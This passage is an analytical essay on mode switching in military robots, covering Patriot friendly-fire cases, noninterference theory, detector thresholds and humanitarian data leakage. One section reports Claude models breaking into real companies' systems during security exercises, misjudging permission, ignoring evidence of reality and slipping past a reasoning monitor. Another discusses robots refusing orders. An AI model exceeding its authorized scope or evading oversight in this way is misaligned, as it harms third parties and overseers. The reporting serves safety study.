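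Close control has a poor record too. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that commanders and developers often think little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfies a requirement for "positive human control". People are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within seconds. An Army general who asked for help with the problem described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

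It makes more sense for an operator to directly approve a change of mode than steering or even shooting, because the mode may change only once or twice in a mission. An operator who has to approve every turn of a boat will soon do so without looking, while one who gets a single request to arm a rescue boat has a reason to stop and read it.

### Switching one way only

Designers could treat the two directions differently. A system might drop from combat to rescue on its own but need a person's approval to go from rescue to combat. The idea is attractive, and it rests on four premises:

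- Wrongly attacking someone is much worse than wrongly holding back.
- A mistaken switch to rescue is easy to undo.
- Switching to rescue only takes permissions away.
- The machine can recognize people who need rescue, and someone is available to approve a return to combat.

The premise about harm implies a threshold for switching to combat. Let *p* be the probability that combat permissions are needed, *A* the expected harm from adopting them wrongly, and *B* the expected harm from wrongly staying in rescue mode. Switching reduces the expected harm only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which means *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*). If *A* is nine times *B*, *p* must exceed 90 percent. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and the argument for treating the two directions of switching differently needs another basis, such as distrust of the machine's own estimate of *p*.

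The premise about permissions holds for force but not in general. A rescue mode also grants permissions, such as approaching people closely, stopping in the open or transmitting on a distress frequency. An explosive boat that switched itself into rescue mode might steer its warhead toward swimmers. The modes a machine may enter must therefore depend on what it is carrying.

#### A rescue robot under fire

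Suppose an armed ground robot is bringing back a wounded soldier when someone opens fire from a tree line. Under the one-way rule, the robot may speed up, change its route and call its operator, but it may not start shooting. If the operator takes two minutes to answer, the soldier may die. In this case *A* and *B* could each be one life, so the threshold falls to about 50 percent.

The navy or army could respond by adding a self-defense rule to the rescue mode, so that the robot may fire at anyone attacking its passenger. This would be lawful in principle for an ordinary military robot, though a crewless medical transport probably may not carry a gun at all. But a self-defense rule depends on identifying attackers correctly. In Iraq, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles. It "had no assigned air defense role", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee,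 but it was allowed to defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. A crew used that permission to fire at what turned out to be a British jet, killing both men aboard.

A self-defense exception gives a system in rescue mode limited permission to fight, so it needs the same checks as any other combat permission. A robot carrying one casualty will usually do better to drive away and rely on an escort than to fight back.

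#### A feigned distress signal

The one-way rule also gives an enemy a way to disarm the machine. If an armed boat guarding a convoy switches to rescue mode whenever it hears a distress beacon, an enemy can draw it away from the convoy with a cheap transmitter. If the enemy then jams the radio, nobody can approve the boat's return to combat, so a switch that was supposed to be easy to undo lasts for the rest of the mission.

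Protocol I's ban on perfidy would not cover luring away an empty boat, because the trick does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Other rules on distress signals might cover it.

The remedy is to split the switch into two decisions. The boat may stop an attack on its own as soon as it detects people who might be out of the fight, because a false alarm then means losing only one attack. To leave its post and help them, it needs a commander's approval or limits that the commander set beforehand, such as "send no more than one boat, and no farther than five miles." Requiring this is compatible with the duty to rescue, since another vessel may be better placed to go.

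#### A lost radio link

Without a communications link, nobody can approve a switch to combat, and the machine has to treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. The rule is meant to work this way, but it can stop a system from firing in time. Hawley says that the Air Force's restrictions in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the restrictions began.

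Losing contact also makes a machine's decisions less reliable. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, because its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the jet as friendly. Because a machine that is cut off tends to have less information, its authority to use force should shrink when contact fails, even if its last order allowed broad use of force.

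Returning to rescue mode is not always the safest response, as these suggested defaults show:

| State when contact fails | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, with survivors in view | Continue the rescue order without any new authority to use force | Leaving could abandon them |
| Rescue, with a request to switch to combat pending | Stay in rescue mode | Silence is not approval |
| Combat, before an attack | Hold fire and go to a preset point | The order and the picture of the area may both be out of date |
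| Combat, with a weapon already on its way | Follow the instruction set before launch: continue, divert or disarm | Simply stopping could leave live explosives adrift |
| A change of mode half completed | Disable weapons, keep clear of people and keep reporting | Permissions from both modes could be active together |

It is easy to overlook that a mission change can be interrupted partway. A drone's link might drop after it has loaded its rescue route but before it has deleted its list of targets. The software should therefore remove the old permissions before granting new ones, so that an interruption leaves the drone with too few permissions rather than too many.

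### Should a robot refuse an order to switch?

Requiring a person's approval does not help if that person orders something unlawful. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and Grimal and Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that future robots should be able to refuse them too. They also suggest that the duty to take all feasible precautions in attack may one day require commanders to let AI question their decisions.

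National rules differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of use to the service. They propose separate "robot rules of engagement", under which several independent systems would each check one thing about an order, such as whether the target is still valid or whether the commander seems to be acting out of revenge or self-preservation. The robot could reject even an order that complied with IHL if it found evidence of human error.

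They compare this with the anti-stall systems that correct a pilot's mistakes. The comparison also shows the risk of such systems because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

The usual objection is that refusing an order takes agency and nuanced reasoning, which a machine lacks. Grimal and Pollard answer by assuming future robots whose decision-making is good enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". A designer today cannot assume that. They also raise the practical worry that refusals would add to the confusion of war. Adding independent checks catches more bad orders but also blocks more good ones. If any of five checks can block an order, and each wrongly rejects 2 percent of lawful orders with independent errors, together they block 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent, of lawful orders.

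Much of the disagreement goes away if machines refuse orders only on the basis of facts they can check. An order to switch a drone to combat while it displays a red cross, or to use a vehicle for an attack while it is assigned as a medical transport, is unlawful on its face. A drone can refuse either order without judging the commander's motives, just as it would refuse an unsigned order. But no drone could have worked out whether the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which governments and lawyers still dispute.

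The second strike of September 2, 2025, falls somewhere between these. A system could plausibly detect two people on an overturned hull, and "do not fire on the shipwrecked" is a common rule. It could have returned the order, citing that rule, and required another senior officer to review it. This might not have changed the outcome, since a lawyer had reportedly approved the strike, but it would have directed the people deciding to the right question, which was whether the men were shipwrecked.

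A machine should also be able to refuse combat permissions, but not an order to give them up. Its side may lose a battle if it wrongly refuses the permissions, but a machine that can refuse to give them up can go on killing after its commander has told it to stop. It should obey an order to cease fire even if it is given no justification to examine.

### What a mode error is

All this assumes that people know which mode the machine is in. A mode error happens when an operator does something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* calls this a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

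The best evidence comes from aviation. In the early 1990s, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long flight in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Shortly before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots. The automatic throttle is still active at that speed and will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Of the four who immediately answered correctly, one was just following what he took to be standard procedure.

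Some pilots could describe the modes correctly afterward but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert. The pilots' failure to use it suggests that a briefing on a robot's modes is a weak safeguard by itself.

Automation adds another problem, because the mode can change when nobody has asked for it. On an automated aircraft, people can make a mode error by doing nothing, whereas on older devices they made them by doing the wrong thing. In the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, that input also put it into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew noticed about 10 seconds before impact.

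A boat for both rescue and combat could easily have the same flaw. Suppose the command "close to 50 meters" starts a slow approach to a survivor in rescue mode and an attack run in combat mode. An operator who has lost track of the mode could give the correct command for a rescue and kill the survivor. A mode error can also occur if the boat's software fails to register a change that the operator believes took effect.

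### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. They hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. The two shootdowns happened in different ways, though people often cite them together as failures of automation.

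Patriot has two modes for engaging targets. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

#### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending toward its base when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the jet's transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command agreed, calling the shot "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

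Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was misidentification, with several contributing factors. The inquiry thought the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

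The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. Here the term means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, without full communications, not that the missile launched itself.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. According to Hawley, batteries therefore kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode, making a launcher ready removed the last obstacle to firing, and the first available launcher engaged the track. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead.

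This is a textbook mode error. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, and the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard against another Tornado shootdown had also created a new combination of settings: one headquarters controlled the launchers' status while the batteries were set to fire as soon as they could.

The official summary is less clear. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC report, quotes the summary as saying that two batteries had reported an incoming missile and that the command center "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The center then ordered a battery to "launch status", violating procedures that the summary does not explain. That wording suggests the staff did want to fire. Hawley's version deserves more weight because Hawley gives a specific mechanism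 and assessed the incidents for the Army, but the evidence for a mode error comes mainly from that one account.

The military did not agree on blame either. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. A Central Command spokeswoman quoted in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) said no disciplinary action was warranted.

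#### Mode or misidentification?

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Misidentification | Yes, the main cause | Yes, a false track |
| Decision to fire | The crew's, within about a minute | None intended, by Hawley's account; the official summary implies otherwise |
| Mode error | None reported | Yes, by Hawley's account |
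| Likely to have prevented it | Narrower criteria, a working transponder or a short delay | Semi-automatic mode, or an order that could not trigger a launch |

Both losses began with misidentification, but only the loss of the F/A-18 also depended on a mistake about the mode, so a perfect mode display would probably not have saved the Tornado.

Patriot's operating mode would have been poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft even if every soldier had known exactly which mode was in force. The Defense Science Board found that its "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The Board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine missiles stopped, so it asked for more operator control and did not suggest abandoning automation.

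Involving more people in a decision does not eliminate misidentification. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Navy investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and said the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Permission that depends on a belief

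The same problem can arise within a trained AI model when what it may do depends on its own assessment of its setting. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models entered real organizations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target to find hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

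Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first thought the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. That would have been an ordinary mode error, in which a system acts in the real world as it would in an exercise. The September assessment withdrew this explanation and found that the models tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

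To investigate, the company replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, the model engaged the target about 69 percent of the time, and adding evidence that the target was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and the remaining engagement was mostly harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

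During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and judged only about 1 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In replays of one decision point, the model said that the target might be real about 11 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time when given stronger evidence of reality, but it went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet ended that line of attack, and in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated alternative.

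A more accurate understanding of the situation would not have been enough, because Opus 4.7 had the facts right but misjudged what it was permitted to do, and Mythos 5's behavior barely depended on its stated beliefs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a related case at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions even though testers had deliberately given it internet access.

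None of the four sets of instructions named the systems that were in scope. The only limit on the permission to attack was the claim that nothing outside the exercise was reachable, and that claim became false. An army could make the same mistake by telling an armed robot at a training range that every vehicle it meets is a target. If an ambulance strays onto the range, the robot will spare it only if it notices that the situation has changed. If the order instead listed the target hulks by position, the robot could avoid attacking the ambulance without noticing the change.

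The comparison is limited because the incidents involved language models in cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards turned off, and the replays were imperfect copies of the originals. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time instead of 80. But like any robot with a mission order, the models in the incidents were working on a task they had been told to complete.

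### Measures that fit these cases

Operators need to see both the current mode and what their next command will do in that mode. A display that read "launchers will fire when ready" might have helped the Patriot director, while one that showed "automatic" in one corner and "standby" in another would not have helped much. Sarter and Woods suggest announcing mode changes by sound or touch, since operators' eyes are usually busy, and showing a running history of what the automation has done. They also recommend fewer modes. Commands should keep the same meaning in every mode or have different names.

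A switch from rescue to combat should require approval from both a commander with the authority to release the permissions and a second person who checks the robot's actual state, including whether survivors are aboard and whether it still displays a protective emblem. The two approvers need separate sources of information. On April 2, two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile, so their agreement was weak evidence. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. An approver who sees only the robot's own account of events could be misled in the same way.

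Requiring two people to approve every action would go too far. Sarter and Woods point out that making everyone consent to every input brings back the workload that automation was supposed to remove. Mode changes are rare enough to justify requiring two people, but one person should be enough to return the system to rescue or order it to cease fire.

Combat permissions should also expire, so that forgetting to cancel one does less harm. Expiry alone may be too slow for a trained model. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's scope immediately before a decision, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A limit stated at the start of a long mission could lose its effect in the same way. It is safer for separate software to check the permitted area, target and time at every use of force, whether or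 not the model is still taking them into account.

Finally, the default should include a way to give up. One of Anthropic's models lost its assigned target and went looking for others. When the company replayed that moment with an option to end the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise after breaking its own target, but the command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into someone else's system. A robot's command to abandon a mission needs testing as carefully as its weapons, and on a rescue the robot should report the survivors' last position before it leaves.

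## Permissions, thresholds and data carried into the wrong mission

A robot can switch modes with all the required approvals and still act on something left over from its last mission. A boat sent to pick up swimmers might keep a permission to fire, a list of targets, or a detector setting chosen for combat. These are all forms of leakage, meaning any effect of one mode on behavior in another that the rules do not allow. Finding leakage requires knowing what counts as an effect and which effects the rules allow. Computer security has had a precise test for effects since 1982.

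### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) covers computers that serve users with different clearances. Its test, noninterference, compares two runs of the same computer. One run executes a sequence of commands, and the other executes the same sequence without the secret users' commands. If the public users would see exactly the same output in both runs, for every possible sequence, the secret users do not interfere with them.

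In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands, G the group whose activity should have no effect, and purge(w) the same sequence without G's commands. If out(w) is what some other user sees after w, then G does not interfere with that user when

out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every possible w.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the definition with this "purge" function. Neither paper concerns robots, but the definition can be applied to missions instead of users. Suppose a robotic boat fights in the morning and rescues swimmers in the afternoon. If it would have treated the swimmers differently without the morning's fighting, the combat has interfered with the rescue.

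An observer who sees the boat pass a swimmer at 50 meters cannot tell whether a leftover combat setting kept it away. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* explains that a monitor can stop a program that takes a forbidden action, but it cannot enforce noninterference, which concerns what the program would have done with other inputs. Testers therefore have to repeat the rescue with different combat histories, or engineers have to analyze the source code.

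Goguen and Meseguer also cover permissions, which they keep in a "capability table" that commands can change during a run. In one of their example policies, only a designated security officer's commands can change the table, much as only a named commander should be able to release a robot's combat permissions. Another policy has an irreversible "bailout" command that drops a user to the lowest clearance. A drone could have a similar command that deletes every permission to use force until it is back at base. That would be safer than a reversible switch, but it would also make a fake distress beacon more useful to an enemy.

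### Why total separation is wrong

If neither mode could affect the other at all, the boat would be unsafe. It would have to plan the rescue as if it had burned no fuel that morning and discard its records of any people it had detected in the water.

On December 30, 2025, US forces attacked three alleged drug boats traveling together in the Pacific. People jumped overboard, and US Southern Command said it "immediately" notified the Coast Guard, which began a search. The Maritime Executive's *Search launched for four survivors after U.S. strike on three drug boats* contrasts this response with the follow-up strike US forces had made that September. In December, a combat command passed survivors' positions to rescuers, as the duty to collect survivors calls for.

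The message did not save the men. The command did not say how many had jumped. The Maritime Executive counted four survivors, while McCluskey and Turse (2026) report that eight men went into nine-foot seas in gale-force winds, with little chance of lasting an hour. They also criticize how long the Coast Guard took. It suspended the search that Friday, three days after the strikes, according to Stars and Stripes. A useful message therefore needs to include the number of people, the time and the position, and to reach someone close enough to help. After a strike in May 2026 left one survivor, the Mexican Navy ran the search, according to Baird Maritime's *Strike on narco-boat in Eastern Pacific kills two, leaves one survivor* (2026). The data may therefore have to pass to another country's forces as well as to another mode.

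Combat missions also need information from humanitarian work. On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them properly in its No Strike List. But the crew had no ready access to the list, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz*. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that the plane had taken off at short notice without the data in its onboard systems.

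The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. Calls from MSF began to reach US officials at about 2:19, but the messages passed through several levels of command, and the firing went on until about 2:38. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised its figure to 42.

Missing data was only part of the cause. The crew had confused the hospital with a Taliban-held building about 400 meters away, and the investigators also blamed fatigue, poor communication and equipment failures. Still, a list on board could have caught the mistake if software had compared it with the aim point, because that check does not depend on what the crew believes the building is. After the strike, the military began loading the No Strike List into aircraft systems before takeoff, which reduces reliance on messages during the flight, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation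 into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016).

### Defining leakage with allowed flows

Goguen and Meseguer distinguish isolation, in which nothing passes between two groups, from channel control, in which information may pass only by a named route. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages. Text may leave the secret side only through the encryption unit, except for address headers, which use a bypass because the network has to read them.

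A definition of leakage needs similar channels. Let h be everything that has happened to a system up to some moment in rescue mode. Let r(h) be the part that happened in rescue mode, including its orders, and a(h) the information that reached rescue mode through allowed flows, such as fuel level and survivors' positions. Nothing leaks into rescue mode if, for any two histories h and h′,

r(h) = r(h′) and a(h) = a(h′) together imply the same behavior.

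The definition for combat mode is the same with the roles reversed. If the rules allow no flows, the definition becomes ordinary noninterference. For software that makes random choices, "the same behavior" has to mean the same probability of each action, which is harder to test.

This definition is an adaptation and calls for some caution, because earlier work on channel control contained errors. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original method for channels was incorrect, as they later recognized, and argues that a theorem in a later treatment was also wrong. More recently, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared formally verified systems and found that they use different versions of noninterference, often with small variations that make it harder to understand what the proofs guarantee. A navy that buys a "proven" separation between modes should ask which property the supplier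 proved.

Under this definition, a boat that deletes its record of every swimmer when it changes mode has no leakage, so the rules must separately require some data flows and set deadlines for them. Controlling a channel also doesn't show that its contents are harmless. People can infer forbidden information from permitted information, a problem that Goguen and Meseguer exclude. If a drone reports 12 wounded soldiers in a wood, the soldiers' enemy may reasonably guess that a unit is nearby.

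### Which flows to require, allow and forbid

The following rules are a proposal for a military system. Some follow from IHL, while others are policy choices.

| Information | Combat to rescue | Rescue to combat |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of wounded, shipwrecked or trapped people | Require, with time and number | Require, but only to prevent or stop attacks |
| Hospitals, shelters and aid convoys | Require | Require, but only to prevent or stop attacks |
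| Mines and unexploded bombs | Require if they endanger rescuers or survivors | Allow, except from machines with medical status |
| The machine's own fuel, damage and location | Allow | Allow |
| Enemy positions | Allow for planning a safe route | Forbid from machines with medical status; otherwise the commander decides |
| Faces, fingerprints and health details | Allow only for treating or identifying people | Forbid for finding targets |
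| Target lists and permissions to use force | Forbid | Not applicable |
| Detector thresholds | Forbid; load the rescue settings | Forbid; load the combat settings |

Positions of civilians are the most awkward entry, because the coordinates that tell one commander where not to fire could tell another where people are hiding. Banning the flow would repeat the failure at Kunduz. It would be better to restrict what the data can do. If T is the set of targets that a system may attack without the rescue data, and T′ the set with it, the rule is

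T′ ⊆ T.

Rescue data may remove targets but never add one. Software can enforce this if the rescue side can access only the no-strike list and the targeting side can only check whether a given point is on it. An image could reveal new targets. If a drone finds 40 people in a school basement and three riflemen on the roof, a photograph would show the riflemen, but a record of the position, the number of people in the basement and the time would not.

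The strict rule can delay an attack after civilians leave. Suppose a rescue team reports that it has emptied the school. An attack on the riflemen that was unlawful because of the expected harm to civilians might now be lawful, so the report would add a target. Under the rule, the combat side has to confirm from its own sources that the school is empty, and the riflemen may keep shooting in the meantime. But if the combat side could act on the report, rescuers would be clearing buildings for attack, and people might stop opening the door to them.

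An enemy could also exploit the rule by sending false reports of civilians to protect its positions. Commanders can limit this by checking who sent each report and reviewing old entries. They should not let entries expire automatically. Although the machine does less harm when a permission to attack expires, an expired protection makes an attack possible again without anyone deciding to allow it.

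### Why rescue and targeting need different thresholds

Detector settings are easily carried into the wrong mission because they are only numbers in a file. Suppose a detector divides an image into patches and estimates the probability p that each patch contains a person. Someone has to choose how high p must be before the software flags the patch.

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Weighing the expected costs, as for a switch to combat mode, means that the software should flag a patch when

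p ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01; if the reverse is true, it is 100/101, or about 0.99. A rescuer should therefore check a patch with a probability of 0.3, but a targeting system should not issue an alert for it.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 30 percent of patches scored 0.3 contain people. A detector that meets this standard on a calm sea may not meet it in fog.

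#### Ten thousand patches

In a hypothetical search area of 10,000 patches, 20 contain people. A detector flags 95 percent of the patches with people and 5 percent of those without. It finds 19 of the 20 patches with people but flags 499 of the 9,980 empty ones. Only 19 of its 518 alerts, or 3.7 percent, are real.

Rescuers can use these alerts because the chance that one is real is above their threshold of about 1 percent. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to check a patch, checking the alerts takes a little over four hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000 patches, and several analysts can share the job. The missed patch is a more serious error than a false alarm, which wastes only half a minute, but a second pass might find it.

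A weapon that acted on the same alerts would strike 499 patches where the detector had wrongly detected a person, along with any homes or animals in them. It would also strike 19 patches containing people whom the detector had identified only as people.

Repeated looks help, but perhaps less than intuition suggests. If the detector could re-examine each flagged patch with independent errors, a second alert would raise the chance that the patch shows a person to about 42 percent, a third to 93 percent, and a fourth to more than 99 percent. But errors are rarely independent when the pictures come from the same camera, because a log that looks like a swimmer in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

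#### A threshold in the wrong mode

If the rescue threshold stays on in combat, the operator gets a flood of doubtful alerts, which is dangerous if anything fires automatically but is easy to notice. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. With the combat threshold still on during a rescue, the software discards a swimmer it detected with a probability of only 0.3, and because it shows no alert, nobody knows to check.

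Data can carry the same error from one mission to the other even if each mode has the right settings. A combat system might give rescuers a list of "all persons detected," which at a threshold of 0.99 would omit most people who are faint or half-submerged. It should pass on the probability for every patch, the time and the detector's version, so the rescue system can apply its own threshold. Damage maps like those from the xView2 competition have a similar problem if they keep only a label such as "destroyed."

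Separate settings cannot remove habits that a model has learned in training, since these are not stored as a threshold that someone can replace.

### Detecting a person does not identify a target

Even a perfect person detector could not identify lawful targets, because it does not detect whether the law protects a person from attack. An image patch with a 0.9999 probability of containing a person could contain a soldier, a farmer or a soldier who has just surrendered.

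The uncertainties also compound. Suppose a system estimates a 99 percent chance that it has found a person, a 90 percent chance that any such person is an enemy fighter, and a 90 percent chance that such a fighter is still fighting. The chance that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 80 percent, but the system's display might show only the 99 percent chance that it has found a person.

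A cost ratio also does not settle whether an attack is lawful. The threshold formula lets a commander accept more errors when the target is valuable, but IHL does not let anyone treat a probable civilian as a fighter because missing a fighter would have serious consequences. Under Article 50 of Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. The ICRC warns that low-quality images can also prevent an attacker from judging the harm to nearby civilians. People may reasonably use a detector to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to decide whom they may attack.

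### When humanitarian data reaches governments and armies

The best-documented case of humanitarian data reaching people's persecutors involves registration records. In 2018, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who needed the "Smart Card" they received to get food, health care and other aid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) found that Bangladesh then gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. The refugees had fled what Human Rights Watch describes as crimes against humanity and acts of genocide by Myanmar's government.

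UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said it had played no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onward used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints. It also said it had "separately and expressly" asked refugees whether they agreed to share their data with Myanmar. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said they had believed the registration was only for a count and for access to services. One found a box marked "yes" on an English-language receipt, although nobody had asked him. The only one who recalled being asked during registration said he did not think he could refuse and still get the card.

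A sample of 24 is too small to estimate how many of the refugees misunderstood, and Human Rights Watch did not report that Myanmar had used the data to attack anyone. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any of the Rohingya in the camps to return. But 21 of the 24 refugees interviewed went into hiding in other camps after learning that Myanmar had verified them for return.

Permission for information to go from A to B, and from B to C, does not necessarily mean it may go from A to C through B, a problem in the theory of channels. UNHCR, for example, had an agreement to share data with Bangladesh, which had an agreement with Myanmar. An army that gives survivors' names to an ally for medical care therefore needs a rule about whom the ally may tell.

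Biometric data can have serious consequences in war because it can identify one person among thousands. *Biometric data flows and unintended consequences of counterterrorism* cites a US government audit office's finding that the US military used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. The figure is not evidence that aid agencies supplied the data. According to Computer Weekly, UN special rapporteur Tendayi Achiume criticized UNHCR in 2020 for requiring refugees returning to Afghanistan to undergo iris scans before they could receive aid.

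Data could also pass between missions through suppliers. *Mapping humanitarian technology* (2024) found that the companies behind humanitarian data systems almost always provide similar services to armed forces or police, sometimes in the same place and at the same time. A shared supplier makes contracts and access records more important, though it does not prove that data has crossed over.

#### The data rules of the Red Cross and UNHCR

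The ICRC's rules on personal data contain articles on specific purposes, further processing, and the destruction of data that is no longer needed. A data protection office and an independent commission oversee the rules. Biometric Update's *Red Cross adopts new biometric data policy* reports that a main concern behind the ICRC's separate policy on biometrics was that data might be used for purposes other than those it was collected for.

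The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which runs a service that traces missing people and reconnects families, has also asked states for restraint. *Restoring Family Links and Data Protection* (International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, 2019), a background paper, calls on states not to request the service's data for non-humanitarian purposes. The resolution that followed recognized the Movement's need to process and transfer such data for exclusively humanitarian purposes. In 2022 the Movement adopted another resolution, on protecting humanitarian data from cyber operations, intrusion and misuse, according to a progress report by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024).

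The existence of a rule is not strong evidence that it will stop a data transfer, especially when people need aid from the organization asking for their consent. UNHCR, for example, has strict written rules. Under its guidelines, it should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of a refugee's country of origin. Its guide on deciding refugee status requires consent each time UNHCR gives information to a new third party, and another policy requires a risk assessment before it enters a data transfer arrangement. But in Bangladesh, UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had done several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" data protection assessment.

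These rules govern humanitarian organizations, so they don't cover a navy's rescue drone. Nor can the navy refuse to collect identities, because Article 19 of the Second Geneva Convention requires parties to record details that help identify enemy sailors they pick up. But it can keep those records out of targeting databases and delete incidental images of faces. Technical separation is more reliable than a written promise, because targeting analysts cannot search a database they have no access to.

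### Yellow food packets and yellow bomblets

Even when a military keeps its own systems apart, the people below can also confuse one mission with another. In October 2001, the United States was both bombing Afghanistan and dropping food there. By November 9, its cargo planes had dropped more than 1.2 million food packets in yellow plastic, according to *Humanitarian Ration Packs Still Yellow, But New Color Due* (Rhem, 2001). The BLU-97 bomblets in American cluster bombs were also yellow, and some lay unexploded on the ground.

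Yellow made sense for each mission on its own. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said both items were yellow to make them easy to see. But people who had found food in yellow packets might approach anything yellow. "Unfortunately, they get used to running to yellow," Myers said in The Washington Post's *Confusion forces food packet change* (2001).

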